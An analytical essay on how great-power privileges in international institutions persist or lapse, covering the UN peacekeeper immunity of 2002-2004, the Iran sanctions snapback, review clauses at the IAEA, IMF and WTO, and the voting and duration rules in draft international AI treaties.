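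In the resolution, the Council asked the court not to start or continue any case against personnel of a UN-authorised operation who came from a state not party to the Rome Statute. The request ran for 12 months from 1 July. The Council said it intended to renew the request for further 12-month periods "for as long as might be necessary", in the words of the United Nations (2002) press release.

The 12-month limit came from the Rome Statute. Under an early draft, the court would have needed the Council's permission to prosecute cases from any conflict the Council was dealing with, so one permanent member could have blocked a prosecution. Singapore proposed the opposite during the negotiations, and Article 16 follows its proposal. A case goes ahead unless the Council asks for a 12-month delay, and any permanent member can veto the request. The Council may renew the delay, but each renewal needs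 nine votes and no veto.

Lawyers doubted that Article 16 allowed the Council to make a blanket request before anyone was under investigation. According to ASIL's *U.S. Drops Plan to Exempt G.I.'s from U.N. Court*, the article may cover only specific cases that could worsen an existing threat to peace.

### One renewal, then too few votes

The Council renewed the request in resolution 1487 in June 2003, by 12 votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. At the same meeting, Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that renewing the request every year could undermine both the court and the Council (United Nations, 2003). The Council again said it intended to keep renewing the request, but the vote was no longer unanimous, as it had been the year before (UN News, *UN peacekeepers exempted from war crimes prosecution for another year*).

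France, a member of the court, could have ended the immunity with a veto but abstained. In *States send clear message to U.S*, the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, an American campaign group, nevertheless interpreted the three abstentions as a warning not to expect a permanent exemption, and the exemption did not become permanent.

In May 2004 the United States asked for an immediate vote on another renewal, more than a month before the immunity was due to end. Human Rights Watch (2004) reported that the United States had given the other members no notice. Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had appeared a few weeks earlier. Annan called the request "of dubious legal merit" and linked his objection to the abuse, according to Expatica (2004).

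The United States then reportedly offered a compromise text acknowledging that this renewal would be the last, according to Scoop's *Global Support for the International Criminal Court Reaffirmed*. It still could not find nine votes. On 23 June the American deputy ambassador, James Cunningham, withdrew the draft "to avoid a prolonged and divisive debate", as quoted in VOA's *US Withdraws UN Resolution Seeking Criminal Court Exemption* (2004). Council members attributed their reluctance to worldwide anger over the treatment of prisoners and to Annan's opposition, according to The Daily Star's *US drops quest for ICC immunity for its troops* (2004). The immunity ended a week later, after two years.

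Renewing the peacekeeper immunity took nine votes, so seven of the Council's fifteen members could end it without voting against the United States. They only had to abstain, or let it be known that they would. At San Francisco in 1945, by contrast, abstentions had helped the great powers.

### What Washington used instead

The United States could do without the resolution because, by June 2004, it had secured bilateral protections with nearly 90 states. RFE/RL (2004) gives this as part of the reason Washington dropped the resolution. In a typical agreement, the other government promises not to hand Americans over to the court. These agreements usually continue until one side gives a year's notice, so Washington no longer had to collect votes every June. Congress had helped by threatening to cut military aid to many members of the court that refused to sign.

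The Council also granted narrower exemptions that had no end date. In August 2003 it authorised a force for Liberia and provided that personnel from states outside the court would answer only to their own country's courts for anything they did there. It put a similar clause in the March 2005 resolution that referred the Darfur conflict in Sudan to the court. The United States could veto any attempt to remove either clause.

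American personnel therefore lost less in 2004 than the withdrawal of the draft suggests. The general immunity had covered every UN operation, while the later protections depended on the place and on who had signed, but were harder to take away. Washington reacted to the lapse by withdrawing some of its personnel from UN peacekeeping, a decision the UN noted "with regret", according to UN News' *United States to withdraw some peacekeepers, UN confirms*. In earlier years it had threatened to veto whole missions if the Council refused the immunity.

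### How the snapback worked

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit the programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and they agreed to lift the sanctions in return.

The Western governments worried about what would happen if Iran cheated. Once the Council had lifted the sanctions, it could restore them only by a new resolution, which Russia or China might veto. Keeping them in force for safety would have left Iran with little reason to sign. The negotiators' solution went into the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July. It lifted the sanctions but set out how they could return:

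1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, all the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

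Under the Iran snapback, the Council voted on a draft to keep sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned if the draft failed. The United States, Britain or France could therefore bring them back with a veto, whereas Russia or China could have vetoed a draft to restore them. A permanent member could file the complaint, veto the draft and restore the sanctions without any other member's vote. Germany could also file a complaint but had no veto, so it needed a permanent member to veto the draft or too few members to vote for it.

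The complaining state could stop the process by reporting within the 30 days that the problem had been solved. Parties were supposed to go through the deal's own dispute procedure first, which could take up to 35 days.

NIAC's *Iran and the UN "Snapback" Deadline*, a memo from an Iranian-American group that supported the deal, calls Russia and China's agreement to the snapback a significant concession. The time limit presumably made the snapback easier to accept. Every provision of resolution 2231, including the snapback, would end ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, 18 October 2015. The old sanctions would stay lifted, and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. This default outcome favoured Iran, so Russia and China only had to wait for it.

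Galbraith compares the snapback with Caron's proposal to let a large majority end a measure, which would have strengthened the elected members. The negotiators of 2015 instead gave that power to individual states, most of them permanent members. She thinks the arrangement was lawful, "though with little room to spare", because a state had to believe that another had seriously broken the deal before it could act. She also expected governments to use such powers rarely, since a state that acts alone suffers politically and governments tend to prefer the status quo.

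### A first attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Resolution 2231 had kept some limits on Iran's arms trade for five years, until October 2020. In August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend them. The Council refused, and the United States then turned to the snapback.

The United States had to explain how a state that had left the Iran nuclear deal could still use a right belonging to its participants. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution endorsing the deal names the United States as a participant, which gave it a fixed right that its departure in 2018 could not alter. Indonesia's ambassador, then the Council's president, cited near-universal opposition to this reading and took no action, according to the news report *UN Security Council Rejects US Snapback Sanctions on Iran*.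 Washington declared the sanctions restored anyway, but hardly any other government acted on the declaration, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

Britain and France were among the opponents because they wanted to save the deal. A 2020 article in Foreign Policy, republished by a Washington institute hostile to the deal, warned them that if they found a loophole to strip a permanent member of its right, others would later use the same method. In 2025, Russia and China tried something similar against Britain and France.

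### August to October 2025

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, according to the IAEA. The deal had allowed it 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and inspectors could no longer verify where the material was.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, often called the E3, offered to postpone the October deadline by up to six months if Iran let the inspectors back, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not meet the conditions, and the E3 notified the Council on 28 August. A complaint took effect after 30 days, so the E3 had to file by about 17 September to use the right before it expired. Filing in August also let them finish the process before Russia took over the Council's presidency on 1 October.

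South Korea held the Council presidency in September and submitted the required draft, which would have decided that the old sanctions "remain terminated", as Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution regarding the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes. Only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it on 19 September, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Nixes Resolution to Halt Reimposition of Sanctions Against Iran* (2025). The draft needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto.

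Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, until 18 April 2026. Their first version would have barred the Council from meeting or acting on the Iranian nuclear file during that time, which would have prevented the E3 from using the snapback. They removed that clause, but Western members still objected that the text required nothing of Iran in return, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The E3 may also have refused because they would have faced the same deadline in April, and any further extension would again have needed Russian and Chinese consent.

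The Council rejected the extension on 26 September by nine votes to four, with two abstentions (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned the next day, three weeks before the right to restore them would have expired. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and an asset freeze.

### Two versions of the law

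Russia and China argue that the complaint of August 2025 had no legal effect and that resolution 2231 ended on schedule on 18 October. They say that the United States broke the deal (the JCPOA) first by leaving it, and that the E3 forfeited the snapback through their own violations. The best-known of these dates from October 2023, when the E3 kept some sanctions that the deal's timetable required them to lift. China's envoy told the Council in September 2026 that "we are witnessing the sunset of the JCPOA", according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*.

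The resolution's wording favours the E3, because it requires only that a participant state believe another has failed to perform, not that the complaining state have kept its own commitments. The 2020 precedent does not help Russia and China much either, because the United States had left the deal and the E3 had not. Still, there is a respectable general principle that a state cannot claim rights under an agreement while breaking it, and no court has ruled on whether it applies here.

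Most of the Council sides with the West. Russia and China objected to holding a meeting on the sanctions in March 2026 but lost the vote 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. They have had more success in obstructing enforcement. The committee that should oversee the sanctions cannot work without a chair, and it has none because Council members have not agreed on who should lead the Council's committees in 2026. Russia and China also rejected eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April for a panel to monitor violations, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

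The panel had a one-year mandate. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend it, but Russia and China vetoed the draft resolution.

| Vote | What the draft would have done | For | Against | Effect of its failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Kept the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | The sanctions return. |
| 26 September 2025 | Extended the deal and the resolution to April 2026 | 4 | 9 | The sanctions return. |
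| 17 September 2026 | Extended the expert panel for a year | 11 | 2, both vetoes | The panel ends. |

The restored sanctions have no end date, so the United States, Britain or France can each veto a resolution to lift them. The panel did have an end date, so Russia or China could end it by vetoing its renewal. Caron's point thus applies to both the sanctions and the panel. Britain's ambassador insisted after the vote that the sanctions remained "fully in force", which is the majority's legal view, but enforcement now depends largely on individual governments. One option is to copy the response to Russia's 2024 veto of the panel on North Korea, when a group of states set up a monitoring team outside the UN, according to The Siasat Daily.

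### Why one lapsed and the other didn't

The holders of either privilege needed nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members to prolong it. The United States could not get the votes in 2004, and the E3 could not have got Russian and Chinese consent in 2025 on terms the E3 liked. The United States and the E3 behaved differently mainly because their privileges allowed them to do different things.

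The immunity protected American personnel while it was in force, but the United States could not use it before it expired to secure protection afterward. When the United States no longer had the votes to renew the immunity, it could only look for protection elsewhere.

The snapback was most useful as a threat. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal, a warning recorded in resolution 2231, so a state that used the snapback would probably destroy the agreement it was meant to enforce. This helps explain why, after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, the E3 opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not go on to the snapback. By August 2025 the choice had changed, because the deal's remaining terms and the right to enforce them would both soon expire.

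Galbraith's reasons for expecting restraint are therefore weaker near an end date. A government that prefers the status quo has less to protect when the status quo is about to expire, and it can present its action as a last chance. The American attempt in 2020 also came shortly before a deadline, though that deadline applied to the arms limits, not the snapback.

Even after the bombing, the E3 offered to postpone the deadline by six months if they kept the right to trigger snapback and got something from Iran in return. This suggests that, despite the war and the loss of inspections, they would not have acted in 2025 without a deadline.

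Using the right also cancelled its end date, because under paragraph 9 of resolution 2231 the provisions due to end in October 2025 would not end if the old sanctions had already returned. The E3 thus used a ten-year power to obtain sanctions that can last indefinitely. The drafters could have made any restored sanctions end on 18 October 2025 as well. The complaint of August 2025 would then have restored sanctions for only three weeks, and the E3 would have had much less reason to file it.

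## Scheduled reviews at the IAEA, the IMF and the WTO

The immunity the United States obtained for its peacekeepers in 2002 ended because it needed a new vote every year. The founding rules of three other organisations also schedule reviews of a great-power privilege, but the privilege continues if the members reach no agreement. The IAEA reserves seats on its Board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The IMF's voting rules give the United States a veto over the largest decisions. The World Trade Organization (WTO) exempts an American shipping law from its rules on trade in goods.

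### The IAEA's seats for advanced states

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council, has 35 members. Each has one vote and none has a veto, so the privilege is always having a seat. Every year the outgoing Board designates the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and adds the most advanced state in any region not represented among them. The annual General Conference elects the remaining members for two years, and those elected members can't be re-elected immediately.

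*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to trace the arguments about these seats. In 1956 India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. By 1969 the United States itself was calling the holders of designated seats "11 de facto permanent members".

Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute put the question of a general review on the agenda of the fifth annual conference, in 1961. A simple majority of those voting could have called a review for the following year. Any amendment would have needed two-thirds of the votes at a conference and acceptance by two-thirds of all members. Unlike the UN Charter, the Statute gave no state a veto at any of these steps.

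On 5 October, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1961), the Soviet delegate argued that Western countries and their allies held 16 of the Board's 23 seats, against three for socialist countries and four for non-aligned ones. He wanted each group to have a third of the seats, and a committee of the three groups to replace the Director General. This was far more than most critics of the Board were asking for. India wanted an ordinary amendment to give Africa and Asia more seats immediately, but thought the atmosphere too bad for a general review. Its delegate pointed out that the United Nations had put off reviewing its Charter because of the international situation.

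Britain's delegate, Mr Michaels, gave the fullest defence of the designated seats. He said the agency was a technical body and all its members gained from the states that could supply help, so those states should have "a somewhat larger voice" than equal representation would give them. India's delegate replied that many countries, including his own, both gave and received help. The British argument is reasonable, but it justifies seats for states that help, whereas the Statute awards seats to states for being advanced.

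The United States, Iran, Switzerland and three other states proposed postponing the question until 1964. They argued that the agency was only four years old and that its new Director General, Sigvard Eklund, needed time to get to know it. The Byelorussian delegate objected that no one would need three years to study the Statute. Tunisia and Czechoslovakia argued more convincingly that the Statute let members raise the question in any year and that a resolution could not take away that right.

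The United States withdrew the draft the next day. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Sixty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1961), the US delegate explained that the basic object had been to avoid a general review in 1962. The conference then unanimously adopted a text from seven other states, among them Czechoslovakia, Ghana and Tunisia. It decided to take "for the time being no action", in the words of the IAEA's *The Question of a General Review of the Provisions of the Statute*, and noted that nobody had formally proposed a review. The Soviet bloc had spent an afternoon arguing for one but never submitted a motion, presumably because it would have lost the vote.

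The IAEA Statute set no date for a general review after 1961. Since then, a state that wants one has had to propose it and win a majority.

### More seats for everyone

States that disliked the Board's make-up turned to ordinary amendments, and the main result was a larger Board.

| Amendment | Seats for the most advanced | Other designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Share held by the most advanced |
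|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Statute, 1957 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 23 | 43% |
| Approved 1961, in force 1963 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 25 | 40% |
| Approved 1970, in force 1973 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
| Approved 1984, in force 1990 | 13 | 0 | 22 | 35 | 37% |
| Approved 1999, not in force | 18 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 42% |

The 1970 amendment passed by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. It benefited the elected members most, but it also gave the advanced states two more seats. West Germany and Italy both had designated seats when it took effect. Poland had complained beforehand about additional "permanent seats" for Western Europe. The 1984 amendment added one designated seat, for China, and Mayhew describes its approval as quick and quiet.

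African and Asian states had much more trouble. In 1977 Africa had 23 per cent of the agency's members (25 of 109) but only 15 per cent of the Board's seats. Five countries asked for five more elected seats, three of them for Africa. Britain doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently, and the United States argued that technology and financial support should count alongside geography. Bangladesh's delegate remarked that the American definition of fair geographical distribution depended on technical knowledge. Niger thought it absurd that regions producing much of the world's uranium could not make themselves heard.

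The Board and the conference referred the question to each other for 22 years. The Board set experts to work in 1995, and they largely agreed on criteria for choosing the most advanced states but not on how much weight each criterion should have. On 1 October 1999 the conference approved an amendment that would add three elected seats and five designated ones, increasing the privileged group's share of the Board.

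Two-thirds of the members must accept the amendment before it takes effect. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances of the 120 needed. The dates in its annex show that 47 states had accepted by August 2007, when the amendment needed 96. It was 49 acceptances short in 2007 and 52 short in 2025, because new members raised the threshold faster than states accepted the amendment.

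Britain, France, Germany and Japan have accepted the amendment. The United States, Russia, China and India are not listed as having accepted it, although Mayhew reports that American delegates have defended the 1999 resolution as the appropriate way to change the Board. These four can hold up the amendment without voting against it.

A second obstacle is that the Board must adopt, and the conference must confirm, a list assigning every member to a region, each by 90 per cent of the votes. Arab states had objected to any list that placed Israel in their region before a Middle East peace. Some states told Mayhew that there was no draft list because even a draft would have been too sensitive, while others told him that there were several.

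At least one state has lost its seat through the yearly designation. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt as Africa's most advanced state in place of South Africa, whose apartheid government India and the Soviet Union had attacked in the 1961 debate. This required no amendment because the seat lasted only a year. A majority of the Board could in principle replace any other designated state, but these states sit on the Board that makes the decision, and few governments would want the agency to work without the United States or China.

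### How 16.5 per cent becomes a veto at the IMF

A member's votes at the IMF depend mainly on its quota, the amount it subscribes. Under Article III of the IMF's founding agreement, the Board of Governors, where every member has a seat, must review all quotas at least every five years and propose changes if it thinks them appropriate. A change needs 85 per cent of the total voting power. No member's quota can change without its consent, so its share can fall only if other members' quotas grow faster.

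The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the IMF, so it can block any decision that requires an 85 per cent majority. The other 190 members together have only about 83.5 per cent. No other country can block such a decision alone, because that takes more than 15 per cent of the votes and Japan, the second largest member, has about 6 per cent.

The founders set the majority required for quota changes at 80 per cent. The table shows what would have happened if it had stayed there. The American shares are approximate.

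| American share of the votes | Everyone else's share | Can the others reach 80%? | Can the others reach 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (1940s) | 67% | No | No |
| 21% (mid-1970s) | 79% | No | No |
| 19% (1980s) | 81% | Yes | No |
| 16.5% (now) | 83.5% | Yes | No |
| 14.9% (hypothetical) | 85.1% | Yes | Yes |

The majority required to change IMF quotas rose in two steps. The first amendment of the IMF's agreement, in force from 1969, required 85 per cent for quota changes that came out of a general review. This was mainly a European demand. The six members of the Common Market together held a little more than 15 per cent of the votes and wanted a joint veto on the most important questions.

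The second step protected the United States. In the mid-1970s the members agreed to double the oil exporters' share of the quotas. The industrial countries had to give up some of theirs, and the American share was about to drop below 20 per cent. The United States accepted this on condition that the required majority was raised. The second amendment, in force from 1978, extended the 85 per cent rule to all quota changes and to amendments of the agreement itself. The United States could insist on this because, until its share fell, it still had more than 20 per cent of the votes, enough to block any amendment under the old threshold.

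The American share of IMF votes has halved since the 1940s, partly through the quota reviews, but the United States has kept its veto. The IMF has no rule like Intelsat's, which let the board pass a decision that only three governors opposed.

If every other member's votes grew by about 12 per cent and the American votes stayed the same, the American share would fall to 15 per cent and the United States would lose its veto. Such an increase would need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can prevent it.

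### What the latest quota reviews changed

The fourteenth review, which ended in December 2010, doubled the quotas and moved more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing economies. China became the third largest member. An accompanying amendment ended the right of the five largest members to appoint their own executive directors, the officials who run the Fund day to day. All directors are now elected, though the United States has enough votes to elect one by itself.

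The governments had hoped to finish by 2012, but Congress did not approve the package until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. The United States lost some goodwill over the delay but no voting power, since the old shares applied until Congress acted. The fifteenth review closed in early 2020 with no increase, mainly because Washington thought the Fund had enough money.

In December 2023 the IMF's sixteenth quota review raised every quota by 50 per cent. Because the increase was uniform, voting shares did not change, although many countries had demanded a reallocation, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. China still has about 6 per cent of the votes but produces roughly a sixth of the world's output.

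Even this increase has had trouble taking effect. It requires the written consent of members with at least 85 per cent of the quotas as they stood on 7 November 2023, according to the IMF (2025). The United States has about 17.4 per cent of the quotas, so the increase cannot take effect without its consent. By the end of October 2024, 42 members with 36.65 per cent had consented and 149 had not, by the IMF's count. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that the Executive Board extended the deadline again in May 2026, to 15 November.

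In its budget request for 2026, the White House asked Congress to approve the quota increase, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains. But in October 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the Fund's resources sufficient, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Governments that want a different distribution of votes must wait for the next review, due by December 2028. A communiqué in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen set the more modest task of developing, by the spring of 2026, principles to guide future discussions.

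The IMF's review clause is the strongest of the three because members must hold the review, and they meet or nearly meet the deadline. It has produced real changes in quota shares. But a review may find that no change is appropriate, and any change requires 85 per cent of the votes, which its supporters can't reach without the state whose share they want to reduce.

The best case for the American veto is that the Fund lends what its members provide, and a large creditor will contribute less if borrowers can change the terms over its objection. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* puts the American commitment at more than $180 billion and argues that the veto is part of what makes the Fund attractive to Washington. President Trump kept the United States in the Fund when he left dozens of other international bodies.

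The veto is also narrower than the Security Council veto. It applies to quotas, amendments, gold sales and a few other large questions, while ordinary loans need only a majority of the votes cast. Even someone who accepts the whole creditor argument could ask why the threshold had to rise as the American share of contributions shrank. Giving the largest creditor extra votes without a veto would also reflect its contribution, but Congress would have less reason to pay.

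### The Jones Act exemption at the WTO

The Jones Act, part of a 1920 American law, requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed. Its ban on foreign-built ships would normally break the rule that governments must treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 let its founding members keep mandatory laws that predated their membership. That permission was supposed to be provisional but lasted 47 years.

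When the WTO replaced the old system in 1995, it abolished these inherited permissions, with one exception. Paragraph 3 of the agreement on goods, GATT 1994, exempts a country's mandatory laws that predate its membership and prohibit the use of foreign-built ships in its waters. Governments had to notify such laws before the WTO began. Only the United States uses the exemption, although the paragraph does not mention any country by name.

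The same paragraph requires a review within five years, and then every two years for as long as the exemption lasts, to examine "whether the conditions which created the need for the exemption still prevail". The ministers of all WTO members are formally responsible for these reviews, but in practice the General Council, where every member has a diplomat, conducts them.

The reviews began at the end of the 1990s and have continued at roughly the required intervals. Japan, the European Union and other members have asked whether the exemption is still justified, and the United States has answered that the conditions for it persist. The General Council has taken note of these statements, and the exemption has remained in force after every review.

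The paragraph doesn't specify the conditions that made the exemption necessary. If they were the weakness of American shipyards or the need for a merchant fleet in wartime, the members could use evidence to argue about whether they still exist. But the exemption was necessary because Congress would not repeal the law, and on that reading the conditions will remain until Congress changes its mind. Even if the members find that the conditions no longer exist, the paragraph neither ends the exemption nor requires a vote on ending it.

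Critics of the exemption would have to find their own way to end it. The General Council works by consensus, so the United States can block a critical finding. An amendment to GATT 1994 that alters members' rights takes effect once two-thirds of members have accepted it, but normally only for those members. The United States could therefore reject the amendment and keep its exemption. Three-quarters of the members could then require it to accept the amendment, leave the WTO or get their consent to stay, but they are unlikely to do so over coastal shipping.

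The other clauses in the paragraph have more effect than the review. The United States must report every year on the ships its yards deliver for this trade. If Congress makes the law more restrictive towards foreign ships, the exemption no longer covers the law, so the privilege can shrink but not grow. Any member may respond with a proportionate limit on American-built ships without seeking permission, provided it notifies the WTO first. This right has little force because American yards build well under 1 per cent of the world's commercial tonnage and sell hardly any of it abroad.

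Defenders of the Jones Act say it keeps shipyards and trained crews available for a war, when foreign ships might not be. Critics reply that American-built ships cost several times as much as foreign ones, that people in Hawaii and Puerto Rico pay the difference in higher prices, and that the fleet has shrunk anyway. This debate takes place almost entirely in the United States. For foreign shipbuilders, the market is only a handful of vessels a year, too small for their governments to put much effort into a review they cannot win.

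## What draft AI treaties say about vetoes and how long they last

An AI agency in which the United States and China held vetoes would matter to every country. Governments have not agreed to create one, but researchers have drafted treaties, and three of the drafts are detailed enough to show who could block a decision and when, if ever, that power would end.

### What governments are discussing

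Berkowitz reported in September that the United States and China would start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments can do all of this without an organisation or a vote.

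At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for closer coordination on safety, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Washington had issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips three days earlier and that Beijing objected to them. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

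At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The summit's formal call was only for states "to begin discussions" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and one candidate to succeed him has called for regulation like that of nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)). Oversight of this kind might eventually need an agency, but no one at the summit seems to have proposed voting rules for one.

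### Three texts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the longest of the three drafts. It comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The agreement would ban very large training runs, require monitoring of AI chips and restrict some research.

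*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* came earlier and accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes its writers as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Much of its text reappears almost word for word in the MIRI draft, which makes the differences over voting easy to see.

The third draft, by the philosopher William MacAskill, has the opposite aim. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes that a group of countries led by the United States build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

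| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power privilege | A veto each for the United States and China | Five reserved seats on the Council, without a veto | 52 per cent of the equity for the United States |
| Amendments need | Consent of every Council member | Acceptance by every party | Two-thirds of the votes |
| Scheduled review | Every three years | Every three years | None |
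| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Interim, until 2045 at the latest |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice | No clause |

None of the three sets a date on which a veto would end.

### The MIRI draft: two members, each with a veto

An Executive Council governs the MIRI agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the head of a technical body that does the daily work. Any new measure needs the consent of every Council member, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council may admit other states, but either founder could block a new member, and each new member would get a veto. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

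Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for this design. No agreement can work without the two countries because they lead the field, and the voting rules should reflect that. An agreement is also easier to adapt if few governments have to approve each change. They leave it to negotiators to decide who else joins the Council, and they expect other powerful states to sign only if the terms suit their interests. The Council's members would fund the regular budget, so the argument for creditors' rights at the IMF also applies here.

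They also write that the Council emulates the board of governors associated with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resemblance is slight, because no member of that board, which belongs to the IAEA, has a veto.

The MIRI draft's amendment rule goes further than anything in the UN Charter. Other parties may recommend changes, but the Council need not adopt them, and the Council's own amendments take effect as soon as its members agree, without a vote or ratification by any other party. Two governments could therefore impose an amendment on everybody else, whereas the small states at San Francisco complained that any one of five governments could stop one. The commentary describes revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the Council's consent.

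Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule on the grounds that it protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax its limits. It does, and this matters in a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. But the rule also lets either government block tighter limits, and that power may prove more valuable than the power to block looser ones.

The MIRI draft has only one sunset clause, and it applies to the regulator's emergency powers. If the head of the technical body learns of a new training method that makes smaller runs dangerous, the draft allows an immediate emergency cut in the size of run that states may permit. After 30 days the cut needs the Council's approval to continue, so either the United States or China can end it by withholding consent.

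The old limit would then return, but it might allow more capable systems than before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. Their draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If the trend continued for three years, a run of that size would produce a system that takes 27 times as much computation today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The draft restricts research on better methods to stop the trend, but they concede that some progress may continue. If it does, a government could loosen the ban by refusing every update.

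The Council must also approve each inspection by consensus, so either founder can block an inspection of its own sites. Both countries would keep watching each other with their own intelligence services, which limits the protection this veto gives. The draft also lets any party take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The Council reviews such actions afterwards, but one member's veto cannot prevent them.

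### A review without a vote, and a treaty without a term

The Council must invite all the parties to a review conference three years after the MIRI agreement enters into force, and every three years after that. Scher and colleagues took the wording of the conference's task from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but shortened the interval from five years to three because AI changes so quickly. They add that even three years may be too long.

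The MIRI agreement's review conference cannot amend anything. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended either, and its parties have adapted it through agreements at their review conferences, but the last three conferences failed. If a review of the MIRI agreement ended the same way, both vetoes would continue and the other parties would wait another three years for the next review. The review clause is stronger than the UN Charter's in one respect, because the Council has to hold the conference.

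The agreement has unlimited duration, which they defend as common in treaties, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention. They still expect the ban on superintelligence to end some day. Their explanation of the draft suggests possible conditions, such as a research field with years of success in making AI systems safe and wide agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, but the operative text contains no test for when the restrictions should lapse. In practice the Council would have to agree to end them, much as the UN Charter's transitional arrangements last until the Security Council finds that it can do without them. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the ban, the Council and its vetoes in force indefinitely.

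Scher and colleagues' draft lets a dissatisfied party leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the party must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure could start a race. They also mention stronger barriers, such as hardware that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips.

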